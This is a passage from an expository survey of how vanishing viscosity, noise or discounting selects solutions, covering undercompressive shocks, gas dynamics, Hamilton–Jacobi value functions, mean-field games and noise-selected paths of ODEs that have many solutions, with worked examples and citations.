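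Such a shock is called undercompressive, and the missing equation is the kinetic relation, which gives u₊ as a function of u₋. The formula above is the kinetic relation for linear diffusion and dispersion. LeFloch traces the idea to work on solids that change phase, by Lev Truskinovsky in 1987 and by Rohan Abeyaratne and James Knowles in 1990. In those solids, viscosity acts as the diffusion and capillarity as the dispersion. Undercompressive shocks also occur in models of thin liquid films and magnetized plasmas.

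A kinetic relation can come from the travelling waves of a more detailed model or from laboratory measurements. LeFloch stresses that no universal criterion can replace it, because each physical regularization leads to its own theory of shocks. For some models, a kinetic relation still leaves several possible solutions, so a further rule must specify when an undercompressive shock forms.

### Why a finer grid may not help

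Solving a conservation law numerically on a grid of spacing h introduces small errors that act like extra terms in the equation. For a typical first-order method, the leading terms resemble ah u_xx + bh² u_xxx, where a and b depend only on the method. The method therefore has its own δ, equal to b/a², which doesn't change as h shrinks. As the grid is refined, the computed solution converges, but possibly to the wrong shock.

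For example, the Lax–Friedrichs method satisfies a comparison principle with a suitable time step, and for the data 1 and −1 it converges to the classical solution, whose value after the jump is −1/2. If the physical system has δ = 2, the correct value is −2/3. LeFloch and Mishra review methods that avoid this error by matching the leading error terms to the physical diffusion and dispersion. They add that exact convergence to the physical shock may be unachievable, so the practical aim is to keep the remaining error small.

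### Boundaries, undefined products and interfaces

For systems of several equations, the limit can depend on the form of the viscosity even without dispersion. Mishra and Spinolo (2011), in *Accurate numerical schemes for approximating initial-boundary value problems*, work out a case with two linear equations for shallow water of height h and velocity u,

h_t + h_x + 2u_x = 0 and u_t + h_x + u_x = 0.

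Water occupies the region to the right of a boundary where (h, u) is held at (2, 1). The water next to the boundary starts at (3, 1). The combination h − √2u travels towards the boundary, so it keeps its initial value there, 3 − √2. Only one more equation is needed to determine both h and u at the boundary, but the boundary data supply two.

Viscosity resolves the conflict through a thin layer in which h and u change quickly. The model's physical viscosity acts only on the velocity equation, so the height equation keeps h + 2u at its boundary value of 4 across the layer. Outside the layer, this gives h ≈ 2.59 and u ≈ 0.71. An artificial viscosity that acts equally on both equations instead keeps h + √2u constant, which gives h = 2.5 and u ≈ 0.65. The two answers still differ in the limit of zero viscosity, where the layer disappears. Mishra and Spinolo found that a standard method, the Roe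 scheme, converges to the second answer rather than the physical one.

Some models, such as those of mixtures of liquid and vapour, contain products like v u_x that are not the derivative of any flux. Suppose u and v both jump from 0 to 1 at the same point. If we smooth the jumps so that v rises just to the left of where u rises, the integral of v u_x is 1. If v rises just to the right, the integral is 0, and if they rise together, it is 1/2. The equation without small-scale terms doesn't determine which value to use. LeFloch and Mishra explain that the theory needs a path from the left state to the right state for every possible jump, and that the travelling waves of a more detailed model can supply these paths.

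A single conservation law can have the same problem if its flux changes abruptly at a point, as on a road whose surface changes at x = 0. *On vanishing viscosity approximation of conservation laws with discontinuous flux* (Andreianov, Karlsen and Risebro, 2009) studies this case. Kruzhkov's inequalities still apply on each side, but we also need a rule for which pairs of values can meet at the interface. Several rules each give unique solutions and L¹ contraction, but different rules can give different solutions for the same initial data.

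A traffic example shows why more than one rule can make sense. Let u be the density of cars and u(1 − u) the flow, on both sides of x = 0. If the density is 0.8 behind that point and 0.2 ahead of it, the flow is 0.16 on both sides, so no cars are lost. This solution is correct if a toll booth at x = 0 lets through only 0.16 cars per unit time, but on an open road the queue would dissolve.

The standard viscosity εu_xx leads to one rule. The flux must have the same value s on both sides of the interface. If the density falls across the interface, there must also be an intermediate density b such that the left flux is at most s between the left density and b, and the right flux is at most s between b and the right density. If the density rises, the fluxes must be at least s on these ranges instead. This rule excludes the toll-booth solution, because the flux reaches 0.25 between the densities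 0.2 and 0.8. Andreianov and colleagues prove that viscous solutions that stay within fixed bounds converge to the unique solution that obeys the rule, provided that neither flux is constant over a range of densities.

### Gas dynamics in one dimension

The Euler equations for a gas without viscosity are a system of conservation laws. In the barotropic case, where pressure depends only on density, they express conservation of mass and momentum. Kruzhkov's proof uses the entropy |u − k| for every constant k, so it doesn't carry over to systems, which generally have too few convex entropies.

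In 2005 Stefano Bianchini and Alberto Bressan proved that vanishing viscosity selects a unique solution for a broad class of systems in one space dimension. They assumed that the system's wave speeds are real and distinct, and that the starting data have small total variation, meaning that the sizes of all their rises and falls add up to a small number. They used an artificial viscosity, adding the same term εu_xx to every equation. The central step was to show that the total variation stays below a bound that does not depend on time or ε.

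In *Vanishing viscosity limit for n×n strictly hyperbolic system of conservation laws*, Haspot and Jana (2025) extend this to viscosities that depend on u and differ between equations. They write the system as u_t + A(u)u_x = ε(B(u)u_x)_x and require that B be invertible and AB = BA. The second condition means that A and B have the same eigenvectors, so diffusion preserves the system's division into families of waves.

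A real gas doesn't meet these conditions. B is not invertible, because viscosity in the Navier–Stokes equations acts on momentum but not on mass. In *From Navier-Stokes to BV solutions of the barotropic Euler equations*, Chen, Kang and Vasseur (2024) solved the problem for a barotropic gas in one dimension. They assumed that the starting data have small total variation and a density bounded away from zero, and that viscosity grows with density at a suitable rate. They proved that the Navier–Stokes solutions then converge to the unique Euler solution of small total variation. They also proved that this solution is stable, in that a sequence of inviscid limits converges to it if their starting data converge to the given data, even if those starting data have large total variation.

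The proof measures the distance between two flows by relative entropy, which behaves like the integral of the squared difference. A small disturbance can displace a shock, and the squared difference between the displaced and the original shock may then grow with time. The proof therefore moves the comparison shock along with the disturbed one, and gives different weights to differences on its two sides. With suitable weights and shifts, the distance to a single shock never increases. *Weak/BV Stability and a-contraction in fluid dynamics* (Vasseur, 2025) describes the rest of the argument. The proof approximates the gas flow by many small viscous waves with adjustable positions to show that any inviscid limit has small total variation. Known uniqueness theorems then identify the limit.

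In this setting, the form of the viscosity should not matter. LeFloch notes that if every family of waves behaves like a convex flux, or has constant speed along its wave curves, one entropy inequality determines the solution among those of small total variation. The barotropic gas meets this condition. The hard part is to prove that the viscous solutions converge to a solution in this class.

The growth condition on viscosity excludes the simplest case, a constant viscosity. *Vanishing viscosity limit to two interacting shocks from the same family* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) treats that case for two weak shocks, one of which overtakes the other. The shocks merge into a stronger shock and send out a much weaker fan in the other family of waves. The paper constructs viscous solutions that converge to this pattern through the collision. In the mean-square norm, the error is of order ε^(1/2)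 before the collision and at most of order ε^(1/4) at any fixed time after it. The paper does not prove that every family of viscous solutions with the same limiting data converges in this way. *Weak-BV Stability and Inviscid Limits for Barotropic Flows with Outflow Boundary Conditions* (2026) extends the convergence and stability theorems of Chen, Kang and Vasseur to a gas on a half-line with an outflow condition at its end.

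All these theorems need small data in some sense. For large data, Gui-Qiang Chen and Mikhail Perepelitsa proved in 2010 that inviscid limits of the barotropic Navier–Stokes equations exist. But Vasseur notes that uniqueness for systems remains open beyond small total variation, even in one dimension.

### Gas dynamics in several dimensions

In two dimensions, the entropy inequality fails to select a single solution even for a flat shock front. Elisabetta Chiodaroli, Camillo De Lellis and Ondřej Kreml showed in 2015 that some starting data with a single straight jump lead to infinitely many solutions of the barotropic Euler equations that all satisfy the energy inequality. Their method, convex integration, adds ever finer oscillations to an approximate solution until the equations hold exactly. Constantine Dafermos had proposed choosing the solution that loses energy fastest, but *Variational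 formulation of hyperbolic conservation laws* (2026) recalls that for some data this criterion does not select the flat solution, because some oscillating solutions lose energy faster.

Vanishing viscosity might do better. Vasseur cites his 2021 proof with Moon-Jin Kang and Yi Wang that in three dimensions a flat contact discontinuity, a jump in density that moves with the gas, is unique within a class of limits of viscous, heat-conducting flows. But Chen, Kang and Vasseur wrote in 2024 that for a barotropic gas in more than one dimension, it was not even known whether inviscid limits form a smaller class than solutions of the energy inequality. *Uniqueness and stability of planar shock wave to 2D compressible Euler equations* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) gave the first selection result for a flat shock. The proof covers a channel that is infinitely long and periodic across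 its width. Viscosity is proportional to density, and pressure is a power of density with an exponent above 1 and at most 2, which includes shallow water. For the starting data of a weak flat shock, that shock is the only inviscid limit of a certain class of Navier–Stokes solutions, so the oscillating solutions are not limits of this class.

As the starting data of the viscous flows approach the flat shock, their variation across the channel must vanish at least as fast as some function of the viscosity. The proof compares the two-dimensional flow with a one-dimensional flow that starts from its average across the channel. The bound on the difference between them grows exponentially with the gradients of the one-dimensional flow. These gradients steepen as viscosity shrinks, so the initial variation must shrink very quickly to compensate. Differences along the length of the channel need not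 be small, and the theorem bounds their later effect in terms of their initial size.

A result for incompressible fluids suggests that such a condition may be necessary, not just a weakness of the proof. *Non-unique vanishing viscosity solutions to the forced 2D Euler equations* (Albritton, Colombo and Mescolini, 2025) derives the threshold mentioned earlier, below which vanishing viscosity selects one radially symmetric flow. The flow is a forced vortex so unstable that, without viscosity, a disturbance can start from nothing at time 0 and grow like t^a. With viscosity, viscous effects dominate until a time T proportional to a power of the viscosity. A disturbance of size about T^a at time T grows to a fixed size by time 1, however small T is, while much smaller disturbances vanish in the limit. The critical size is therefore of order T^a, which is also a power of the viscosity. It is unknown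 whether flat shocks in a compressible gas have a similar threshold, or what happens to strong shocks and to disturbances across the channel that fade more slowly than the theorem requires.

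## The value function of a deterministic control problem

Kruzhkov's inequalities make the vanishing-viscosity limit of a single conservation law independent of the details of the viscosity. Optimal control has a close parallel, in which the unknown function is the lowest cost an agent can achieve from each starting point. Vanishing noise often determines this cost but not which action the agent should take.

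### Leaving an interval as fast as possible

An agent at a point x between −1 and 1 can move at any velocity v from −1 to 1 and wants to reach either end of the interval as soon as possible. The value function u(x) is the least time this takes from x. Here it is 1 − |x|, the distance to the nearer end, but in harder problems we have to solve an equation to find it.

If the agent moves at velocity v for a short time h, it arrives at x + vh and still needs the time u(x + vh). The best choice of v therefore gives

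u(x) = min over v of [h + u(x + vh)].

Where u has a slope, u(x + vh) is about u(x) + vh u′(x). The smallest possible value of v u′ is −|u′|, so dividing by h leaves 0 = 1 − |u′|. The value function thus satisfies

|u′| = 1, with u(−1) = u(1) = 0.

This is a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, the general form of which is H(x, u, u′) = 0. The function H is the Hamiltonian.

No function with a slope at every point solves the problem, because a function that is zero at both ends has slope zero somewhere in between. If we allow corners, there are infinitely many solutions. Take any finite set of points that includes −1 and 1, and let u(x) be the distance from x to the nearest of them. This zigzag has slope +1 or −1 everywhere except at its corners. With the points −1, 0 and 1, u gives an exit time of zero at the centre of the interval, which is impossible. If the points are close enough together, u stays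 as close to zero as we like.

### Why noise fixes the sign

Now let small random pushes disturb the motion:

dX = v dt + √(2ε) dW.

Here ε is the viscosity, and the random part of the motion has variance 2εh over a time h. By Taylor's formula, the expected value of u after that time is about u + h(v u′ + εu″). The equation becomes

−εu″ + |u′| = 1.

By symmetry, u′ is zero at x = 0 and negative to the right of it. For x > 0, w = −u′ therefore satisfies εw′ + w = 1 with w(0) = 0, which gives w = 1 − e^(−x/ε). Integrating from x to 1, and reflecting for negative x, gives

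u = 1 − |x| − ε(e^(−|x|/ε) − e^(−1/ε)).

This differs from 1 − |x| by less than ε, so it converges to the true exit time as ε → 0. At ε = 0.1, the expected time from the centre is about 0.9 instead of 1, because the noise moves the agent off the centre and the agent then heads for the nearer end.

With the opposite sign, εu″ + |u′| = 1, the solution is minus the previous one, and it converges to |x| − 1. Setting ε = 0 gives |u′| = 1 in both cases, but exit times would be negative under the second limit. Random motion cannot produce the second equation, because a variance cannot be negative and so noise always adds +εu″ to the expected rate of change of u.

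The reversed equation applies when the agent maximizes a payoff instead of minimizing a cost. If the agent receives −1 per unit of time, its value function is minus the exit time, which satisfies the reversed equation. We can tell from the viscous term whether u is a cost or a payoff, but not from |u′| = 1 alone. *Hamilton-Jacobi equations in metric spaces* (2023) treats H = 0 and 0 = H as different equations because the definition of a solution uses inequalities.

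### Viscosity solutions

In the early 1980s Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions found a definition that selects the same limit without mentioning noise. Suppose a smooth function φ touches the viscous solution u from above at x, meaning that φ = u at x and φ ≥ u nearby. Then φ′ = u′ and φ″ ≥ u″ at x, so

|φ′| − 1 = εu″ ≤ εφ″.

The right side vanishes as ε → 0, which leaves |φ′| ≤ 1. If φ touches from below, the same reasoning gives |φ′| ≥ 1. For a general equation H(x, u, u′) = 0, a continuous function u is a viscosity solution if it meets two conditions:

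- H(x, u, φ′) ≤ 0 wherever a smooth φ touches u from above
- H(x, u, φ′) ≥ 0 wherever a smooth φ touches u from below

A function that meets the first condition is a subsolution, and one that meets the second is a supersolution.

At the peak of 1 − |x|, a smooth function that touches from above must have a slope between −1 and 1, which the first condition allows, and no smooth function can touch from below. At the bottom corner of |x| − 1, a horizontal line touches from below with slope 0, which violates the second condition. The same test excludes every zigzag with a downward-pointing corner inside the interval, and 1 − |x| is the only zigzag without such a corner. The corners correspond to shocks because, if u solves u_t + u_x²/2 = εu_xx, its slope u_x solves the viscous Burgers' equation.

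The comparison principle shows that there are no other viscosity solutions. Let v be a subsolution and u a supersolution, both zero at the ends. For θ slightly below 1, the slope of θv is at most θ in size. If u − θv were smallest at an interior point, θv plus a constant would touch u from below there, and its slope would have to be at least 1 in size, which is impossible. The minimum is therefore at an end, where u − θv = 0. Hence u ≥ θv, and letting θ → 1 gives u ≥ v. (If v has corners, averaging it over very short intervals first makes it smooth.) Every viscosity solution is both a subsolution and a supersolution, so of any two, each is at least as large as the other, and they are equal.

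This also explains why the limit is the same for a very large class of noise. If φ ≥ u everywhere, the expected value of φ after a random push is at least that of u, whatever the distribution of the push. If the noise also has a vanishing effect on the expected rate of change of every smooth φ, the limit satisfies the same two inequalities. Small jumps, steps on a fine grid and noise that varies with position all qualify, provided the exit time still tends to zero at the ends. Guy Barles and Panagiotis Souganidis proved a general theorem of this kind in 1991.

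### A value without a choice of action

Where the value function u has a slope, the best action is to move in the direction in which u falls. For example, if the cost of moving is half the square of the velocity, the optimal velocity is minus the gradient of u, as Gomes, Mitake and Terai (2020) note in *The selection problem for some first-order stationary mean-field games*. At x = 0 in the exit problem, the limit has a corner instead, and going left or right takes the same time, 1. The viscous solutions don't break the tie, because their slope at 0 is zero for every ε, so all velocities are equally good there. The noise pushes the agent to one side or the other, and the agent leaves through each end with probability one half.

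Now suppose a slight wind changes the agent's velocity from v to v + δ, where δ is small and there is no noise. From the centre, the agent takes time 1/(1 + δ) to reach the right end and 1/(1 − δ) to reach the left end. It should therefore go right if δ is positive and left if δ is negative, however small δ is. The value at the centre tends to 1 as δ tends to 0 from either side.

With both wind and noise, the action depends on their ratio. Suppose δ = cε with c ≥ 0. The point at which the agent is indifferent moves to about −δ, so an agent that starts at 0 is already slightly to its right. The probability of a later crossing far enough to leave on the left can be calculated exactly, and the chance of leaving on the right tends to

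1 − ½e^(−c).

This limiting probability is 0.5 for c = 0, about 0.82 for c = 1 and about 0.98 for c = 3. Changing the sign of c changes the probability from p to 1 − p. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore the limit for some c, while the value at the centre tends to 1 for every c.

The comparison principle guarantees only that a small perturbation changes the two costs by a small amount. When the costs are equal, even a small change can break the tie either way.

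### Long-run average cost

Many control problems have no exit, so the agent incurs a running cost forever. The total cost is usually infinite, so a natural aim is to minimize the average cost per unit time. But a finite one-time cost doesn't change this average, so the value function is underdetermined, even among viscosity solutions.

For example, let an agent move on a circle and pay v²/4 + V(x) per unit time, where V is zero at two points A and B and positive elsewhere. Resting at either point is free, so the least average cost is zero. Moving at speed v costs (v²/4 + V)/v per unit distance, which is smallest, at √V, when v = 2√V. Let d(A, x) be the least cost of moving between x and A, a relative of the quasipotential in Freidlin–Wentzell theory, and suppose that d(A, B) = 1. The equation for the value function is (u′)² = V, and

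u(x) = min{a + d(A, x), b + d(B, x)}

is a viscosity solution whenever a and b differ by at most 1. Here a and b act as one-off charges for settling at A or B. Adding the same constant to both changes no decision, but b − a can still be anything from −1 to 1. The earlier uniqueness proof fails because multiplying by θ no longer creates a strict inequality where V = 0. For some exit problems in which the running cost can vanish, Malisoff, in *Bounded-From-Below Solutions of the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation for Optimal Control Problems*, recovers uniqueness by requiring the solution to be bounded below and zero on the target. The circle has no target.

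A standard remedy is to weight the cost at time t by e^(−λt) and then let the discount rate λ go to 0. In the example, the discounted value function u_λ is the unique viscosity solution of λu + (u′)² = V. Pierre-Louis Lions, George Papanicolaou and Srinivasa Varadhan introduced this method in the 1980s. They showed that the solutions, after subtracting a constant that depends on λ, converge along suitable sequences of λ, but they did not show that different sequences have the same limit. Davini, Fathi and colleagues (2014) proved in *Convergence of the solutions of the discounted equation* that all sequences have the same limit if the Hamiltonian is continuous, convex in the slope, and tends to infinity as the slope does.

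The theorem also characterizes the limit using Mather measures, which are the long-run distributions of position and velocity that achieve the least average cost. We can shift the running cost so that this least average is zero. An agent that starts at random from such a distribution and follows the corresponding motion then has zero expected cost at every time, so its expected discounted cost is also zero. The optimal cost cannot be higher, so the average of u_λ over the distribution is at most zero. Davini and colleagues proved that the limit is the largest subsolution with this property for every Mather measure. On the circle, the condition means u(A) ≤ 0 and u(B) ≤ 0, so the limit is min{d(A, x), d(B, x)}, which has equal charges a = b = 0.

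For a similar example with two resting points, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *A new selection problem for degenerate viscous Hamilton–Jacobi equations*, point out that other forms of discounting give the same limit. A small extra running cost λg(x) can change the limit. Resting at A then costs an extra λg(A) per unit time over an effective period of 1/λ, which adds up to g(A). By choosing g, we can obtain any difference b − a from −1 to 1. Chen and Zhu prove that such a term can select any prescribed solution for a broad class of convex Hamiltonians. If the extra cost is instead of order λ^α, it has no effect on the limit when α > 1 and may destroy convergence when α < 1.

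### When a second player makes the limit disappear

In problems with one decision-maker, the Hamiltonian is convex because it is a maximum of functions linear in the slope. An opponent adds a minimum, which can make the Hamiltonian nonconvex. Ziliotto (2018), in *Convergence of the solutions of the discounted Hamilton-Jacobi equation*, used a game to show that the limit may not exist in the nonconvex case, even in one dimension.

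The game has two states. In each round, Player 2 announces a probability of playing 1 rather than 0, and Player 1 then chooses 1 or 0. In the first state, Player 2 pays Player 1 one unit if both play 1 and two units if both play 0. If their choices differ, nobody pays and the game moves to the other state, where the payments go in the opposite direction. Player 2 may announce only the probabilities 2 − √2 and 2 − √2 + 4^(−n) for n = 1, 2, 3, ...

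Without this restriction, a nearly optimal probability would be 2 − √2 + kλ, where k = 3/4 − 1/√2, or about 0.043. If kλ equals 4^(−n), Player 2 can use this probability. If kλ is half of 4^(−n), the nearest permitted probability differs from it by an amount proportional to λ. Player 2 then loses an amount of order λ per round for about 1/λ rounds, so the total loss does not vanish. The discounted value from the first state tends to 1/√2, or about 0.71, along the first sequence of discount rates, but eventually stays above 0.76 along the second. Ziliotto turned the game into a Hamilton–Jacobi equation on a circle with the same behaviour.

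*The Selection problem for discounted Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (2016) proves convergence in some nonconvex cases. For systems of coupled equations, convexity isn't enough to guarantee convergence, as Ishii (2022) showed with a counterexample in *The vanishing discount problem for monotone systems of Hamilton-Jacobi equations*.

### Vanishing noise with no exit

With noise, the agent on the circle can no longer rest at A or B at zero cost, because it has to keep correcting random displacements. Near a resting point, V is about κ²y², where y is the distance from it. The best correction is a velocity of −2κy, which keeps the variance of y at ε/(2κ). Control and displacement then each add κ²y² to the cost per unit time, for an expected total of εκ. Flatter wells have a smaller κ, so staying in them has a lower expected cost.

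If the discount rate is λ, these costs add up to εκ/λ. The limit therefore depends on how fast λ and ε vanish relative to each other. Mitake, Ni and Tran (2026), in *Vanishing discount and viscosity selection problems for mechanical Hamilton–Jacobi equations*, prove that if λ/ε tends to a positive number η, the value function converges to

min{κ_A/η + d(A, x), κ_B/η + d(B, x)},

with the corresponding formula for more wells and dimensions. If λ/ε tends to infinity, the κ terms vanish and the limit is the same as without noise. Wang and Zhang (2025), in *On the vanishing viscosity limit of Hamilton-Jacobi equations with nearly optimal discount*, had proved convergence in that regime for general smooth, strictly convex Hamiltonians that grow faster than linearly in the slope. If λ/ε tends to 0 and one well has the lowest κ, only that well matters. After subtracting a constant that grows without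 bound, the limit is the cost of reaching it.

These limits lead to different actions. Let κ_A = 1 and κ_B = 1.5, and start the agent at a point where reaching A costs 0.7 and reaching B costs 0.3. If discounting dominates, the agent should go to B. If η = 1, the total cost is 1.7 for A and 1.8 for B, so it should go to A. If η is below 1/2, even an agent already at B should move to A. The long-run average cost tends to zero whichever well the agent chooses, so the original problem gives no reason to prefer either.

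Without discounting, the noisy problem has a single value function up to a constant, but this function may not have a limit as the noise vanishes. Guerra and Sánchez-Morgado (2012), in *Vanishing viscosity limits for space-time periodic Hamilton-Jacobi equations*, show that the limit exists if the optimal long-run motions are finitely many unstable periodic orbits and only one of them minimizes a quantity that plays the role of κ. Liu, Tran and Yu, in *Nonexistence of vanishing-viscosity limits for mechanical Hamiltonian ergodic problems*, construct a one-dimensional example with no limit, which answers a question of Hans Rudolf Jauslin, Heinz-Otto Kreiss and Jürgen Moser in the negative.

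Mitake and colleagues adapt the construction to a discount rate of ε^α with α > 1. Both wells have κ = 1, but V contains an extra term proportional to |y|^(2β) sin(log log(1/|y|)), with a plus sign at one well and a minus sign at the other. Noise spreads the agent over a distance of about √ε, so the sign of the sine at that scale determines which well has the lower cost. The costs differ only by order ε^β per unit time. Because β < α, the difference accumulated over a period of 1/ε^α grows without bound as ε shrinks, while the preferred well keeps alternating.

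The alternation is extremely slow. The sine reaches +1 at ε ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁵ and next reaches −1 at ε ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹⁷, so reducing the noise in a simulation or experiment would not reveal that the limit doesn't exist.

### Values at places nobody visits

A value function can also be undetermined at places that no agent occupies. Gomes and colleagues study a mean-field game, a model of a very large population in which each agent's cost depends on how crowded its position is. In their example on a circle of length 1, an agent at x moving with velocity v has cost ½v² − π cos(2πx) + m(x) per unit time, where m is the population density. The agents gather around x = 0 until crowding cancels the advantage of being there. The resulting density is unique and equals π cos(2πx) where the cosine is positive and zero on the other half of the circle.

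The value function is constant on the occupied half. On the empty half, the equations for weak solutions only bound the size of its slope from above, so infinitely many functions satisfy them. They all describe the same population with the same behaviour.

Discounting adds information about the empty half. In the discounted model, agents leave at rate ε and new ones arrive at the same rate, spread evenly over the circle, so every position has some agents. Gomes and colleagues derive an inequality for any limit of the discounted solutions as ε → 0. In the example, this inequality selects the largest value function that the slope bound allows, up to a constant. That function is the actual cost of travelling from each empty position to the occupied half.

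## Differential equations with many solutions from one starting point

In the exit problem, an agent at the centre has two equally fast ways out, and vanishing noise sends it each way half the time. The same ambiguity can arise in a differential equation, even without an agent making choices. In one dimension, vanishing noise usually selects the paths that leave the starting point immediately, but their probabilities depend on the noise. In two dimensions, there may not be even a random limit as the noise vanishes.

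### The Peano phenomenon

Let a particle on a line start at x = 0 and obey

dx/dt = sgn(x)√|x|,

where sgn(x) is 1 for positive x, −1 for negative x and 0 at x = 0. The velocity at 0 is zero, so one solution stays there forever. Another is x = t²/4, whose velocity t/2 equals √(t²/4). The particle can also wait at 0 until any time t₀ and then leave along (t − t₀)²/4 or −(t − t₀)²/4. This non-uniqueness is the Peano phenomenon, named after Giuseppe Peano, who proved that a continuous velocity guarantees at least one solution.

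The particle can leave 0 because the velocity rises steeply enough there. Travelling from 0 to x takes time ∫₀ˣ dy/√y = 2√x, which is finite. If the velocity were x instead, the time would be ∫₀ˣ dy/y, which is infinite, so a particle at 0 could never leave.

Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Noise Limit for High-Dimensional ODE with Measurable Drift*, gives the example of a leaking container whose water level h falls at the rate 2√h. Once the container is empty, the equation doesn't determine when it ran dry or how full it was. If time is reversed, the same equation allows the level to stay at zero for any length of time and then rise.

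### Why noise removes the waiting solutions

Now add Brownian motion:

dX = sgn(X)√|X| dt + ε dW.

For every ε > 0 this equation has exactly one random solution. To cover a distance x from 0, the noise needs a time of about x²/ε² and the drift a time of about √x. The noise is therefore faster up to a distance of about ε^(4/3), which it covers in a time of about ε^(2/3). Beyond that, the drift is faster. *The transition point in the zero noise limit* (Delarue and Flandoli, 2014) builds a proof on this change from noise to drift.

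We can justify this estimate by changing units. If we measure distance in units of ε^(4/3) and time in units of ε^(2/3), ε disappears from the equation. At ε = 0.001, for example, the unit of distance is 0.0001 and the unit of time is 0.01. The rescaled process Y has noise amplitude 1 and is the same for every ε, so reducing ε means looking at Y over larger distances and longer times. Y eventually escapes to plus or minus infinity. Once it reaches 3, for example, the chance that it ever returns to 0 is only about 0.04 percent. The time X spends near 0 before escaping is the time Y spends there multiplied by ε^(2/3), which vanishes as ε goes to 0.

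*Zero noise limits using local times* (Trevisan, 2013) gives a short proof that tracks |X|, the particle's distance from the origin. The proof is simplest for the drift sgn(x), which moves the particle away from 0 at speed 1. At 0, noise in either direction increases |X|, so it adds an outward push. Ignoring this push gives a lower bound on |X| of t minus a random term of order ε. The drift never exceeds 1, which gives an upper bound of t plus another term of order ε. After a brief initial period, the particle is therefore too far from 0 to change sign, and it follows either t or −t. For the drift √|x|, which is zero at the origin, the outward push from the noise starts the particle moving.

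The first general theorem dates from 1982, when R. Bafico and P. Baldi computed the mean time the particle takes to leave a small interval. As Zhang restates their result, every zero-noise limit follows one of the two extreme paths for some time, provided that the drift near 0 is strong enough for both to leave in finite time. In *The zero-noise limit of SDEs with L∞ drift* (2022), Fjordholm, Musch and Pilipenko extend this to discontinuous drifts and show that the mean exit time converges to the average of the two extreme paths' exit times, weighted by the probability of each path. For the drift sgn(x)√|x| on the interval from −1 to 1, both extreme paths exit at time 2, so the mean exit time converges to 2. No solution of the original equation exits sooner, so the limiting path leaves 0 immediately with probability 1.

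If the drift is √|x| on both sides of 0, it points to the right everywhere except at 0, and t²/4 is the only solution that leaves the origin immediately. Without noise, the solutions that wait at 0 still exist. Fjordholm and colleagues prove that the noisy particle converges to t²/4 with certainty as the noise vanishes, so the limit selects a single solution.

They also construct a drift for which the particle can stay at 0 even in the limit of vanishing noise. The drift is √x to the right of 0 and −√|x| to the left, except on thin intervals near −1/2, −1/4, −1/8 and so on, where it comes so close to zero that a particle without noise could never get through. The intervals are so thin that the noise still sends the particle left half of the time. But the equation without noise has no solution that leaves 0 to the left, so in the limit the particle follows t²/4 with probability 1/2 and stays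 at 0 forever with probability 1/2.

### The weights of the two paths

When the two sides differ, symmetry no longer determines the probabilities. Let the drift a(x) be A₊x^γ for positive x and −A₋|x|^γ for negative x, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. Let p be the probability that the particle reaches b before −b.

To find p, look for a function s, the scale function, for which the expected value of s(X) never changes. By Taylor's formula, this requires

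a s′ + ½ε²s″ = 0.

The solution with s(0) = 0 and s′(0) = 1 has s′(x) = exp(−(2/ε²)∫₀ˣ a(y) dy). When the particle leaves the interval, the expected value of s is p s(b) + (1 − p) s(−b). This must equal s(0) = 0, so

p = |s(−b)| / (s(b) + |s(−b)|).

On the right, s(b) is the integral of exp(−2A₊y^(1+γ)/((1+γ)ε²)) from 0 to b. Substituting y = (ε²/A₊)^(1/(1+γ)) z shows that, for small ε, it is close to a constant times (ε²/A₊)^(1/(1+γ)). The left side has the same constant, with A₋ in place of A₊. The constant and ε cancel, which leaves

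p → A₊^(1/(1+γ)) / (A₊^(1/(1+γ)) + A₋^(1/(1+γ))).

For γ = 1/2, A₊ = 8 and A₋ = 1, the powers are 8^(2/3) = 4 and 1^(2/3) = 1, so the particle follows the upper path 16t² with probability 4/5 and the lower path −t²/4 with probability 1/5. The upper path is four times as likely as the lower one, although its drift coefficient is eight times as large.

Fjordholm and colleagues prove a more general rule. The particle can be pictured on top of a hill whose steepness at each point equals the strength of the drift. At a small depth u below the top, the hillside is some horizontal distance from the top on each side. The odds of going right rather than left converge to the limit of the left distance divided by the right distance as u → 0, if that limit exists. In the example, the hill is four times as wide on the left as on the right, so the odds of going right are 4 to 1.

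If the exponents differ, the probability that the particle leaves on the side with the smaller exponent tends to 1 as the noise vanishes. For example, with a drift of x^(1/3) on the right and −1000√|x| on the left, the particle almost certainly goes right when the noise is small enough, because the drift on the right is stronger very close to 0.

The weights can also fail to converge. Let γ = 1/2 and A₊ = 1, and replace A₋ by 2 + sin(log log(1/|x|)), which oscillates slowly between 1 and 3 as x approaches 0. At noise amplitude ε, only its value at a distance of about ε^(4/3) from 0 matters, so the probability of the upper path keeps oscillating between about 0.32 and 0.5 as ε shrinks. The weights can still converge if the changes are rapid. Fjordholm and colleagues study a drift whose strength jumps between ½|x|^γ and (3/2)|x|^γ infinitely often near 0, and prove that the jumps average out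 and each path gets weight 1/2.

### Other perturbations give other weights

Suppose the noise amplitude is εσ(x), where σ depends on position. In the scale function, a is then divided by σ², so a larger variance has the same effect as a weaker drift. If the variance is 8 times as large to the right of 0, the drift of strength 8 acts like a drift of strength 1, and the weights become equal. By choosing the variance on one side, we can obtain any weight strictly between 0 and 1. This works only if σ jumps at 0, because a continuous σ has nearly the same value on both sides at the tiny distances where the selection takes place, and so leaves the weights unchanged.

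A steady push without noise makes the outcome certain. If the velocity is a(x) + ε, the particle moves up from the start, and its trajectory converges to the upper path as ε → 0. With velocity a(x) − ε, it converges to the lower path.

When a push and noise act together, the effect of the push depends on their relative size. The drift begins to dominate noise of amplitude ε at distances of about ε^(4/3) from the starting point, where the drift is of order ε^(2/3). A push must be comparable to this drift to change the weights. A push of size ε is much smaller, so it determines the path when it acts alone but has no effect on the limit when combined with noise of amplitude ε.

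| Perturbation, for γ = 1/2, A₊ = 8, A₋ = 1 | Weight of the upper path |
|---|---|
| Brownian noise of amplitude ε | 4/5 |
| The same, with 8 times the variance on the right | 1/2 |
| The same, with 8 times the variance on the left | 16/17 |
| A push of +ε, no noise | 1 |
| A push of −ε, no noise | 0 |
| A push of +ε and Brownian noise of amplitude ε | 4/5 |

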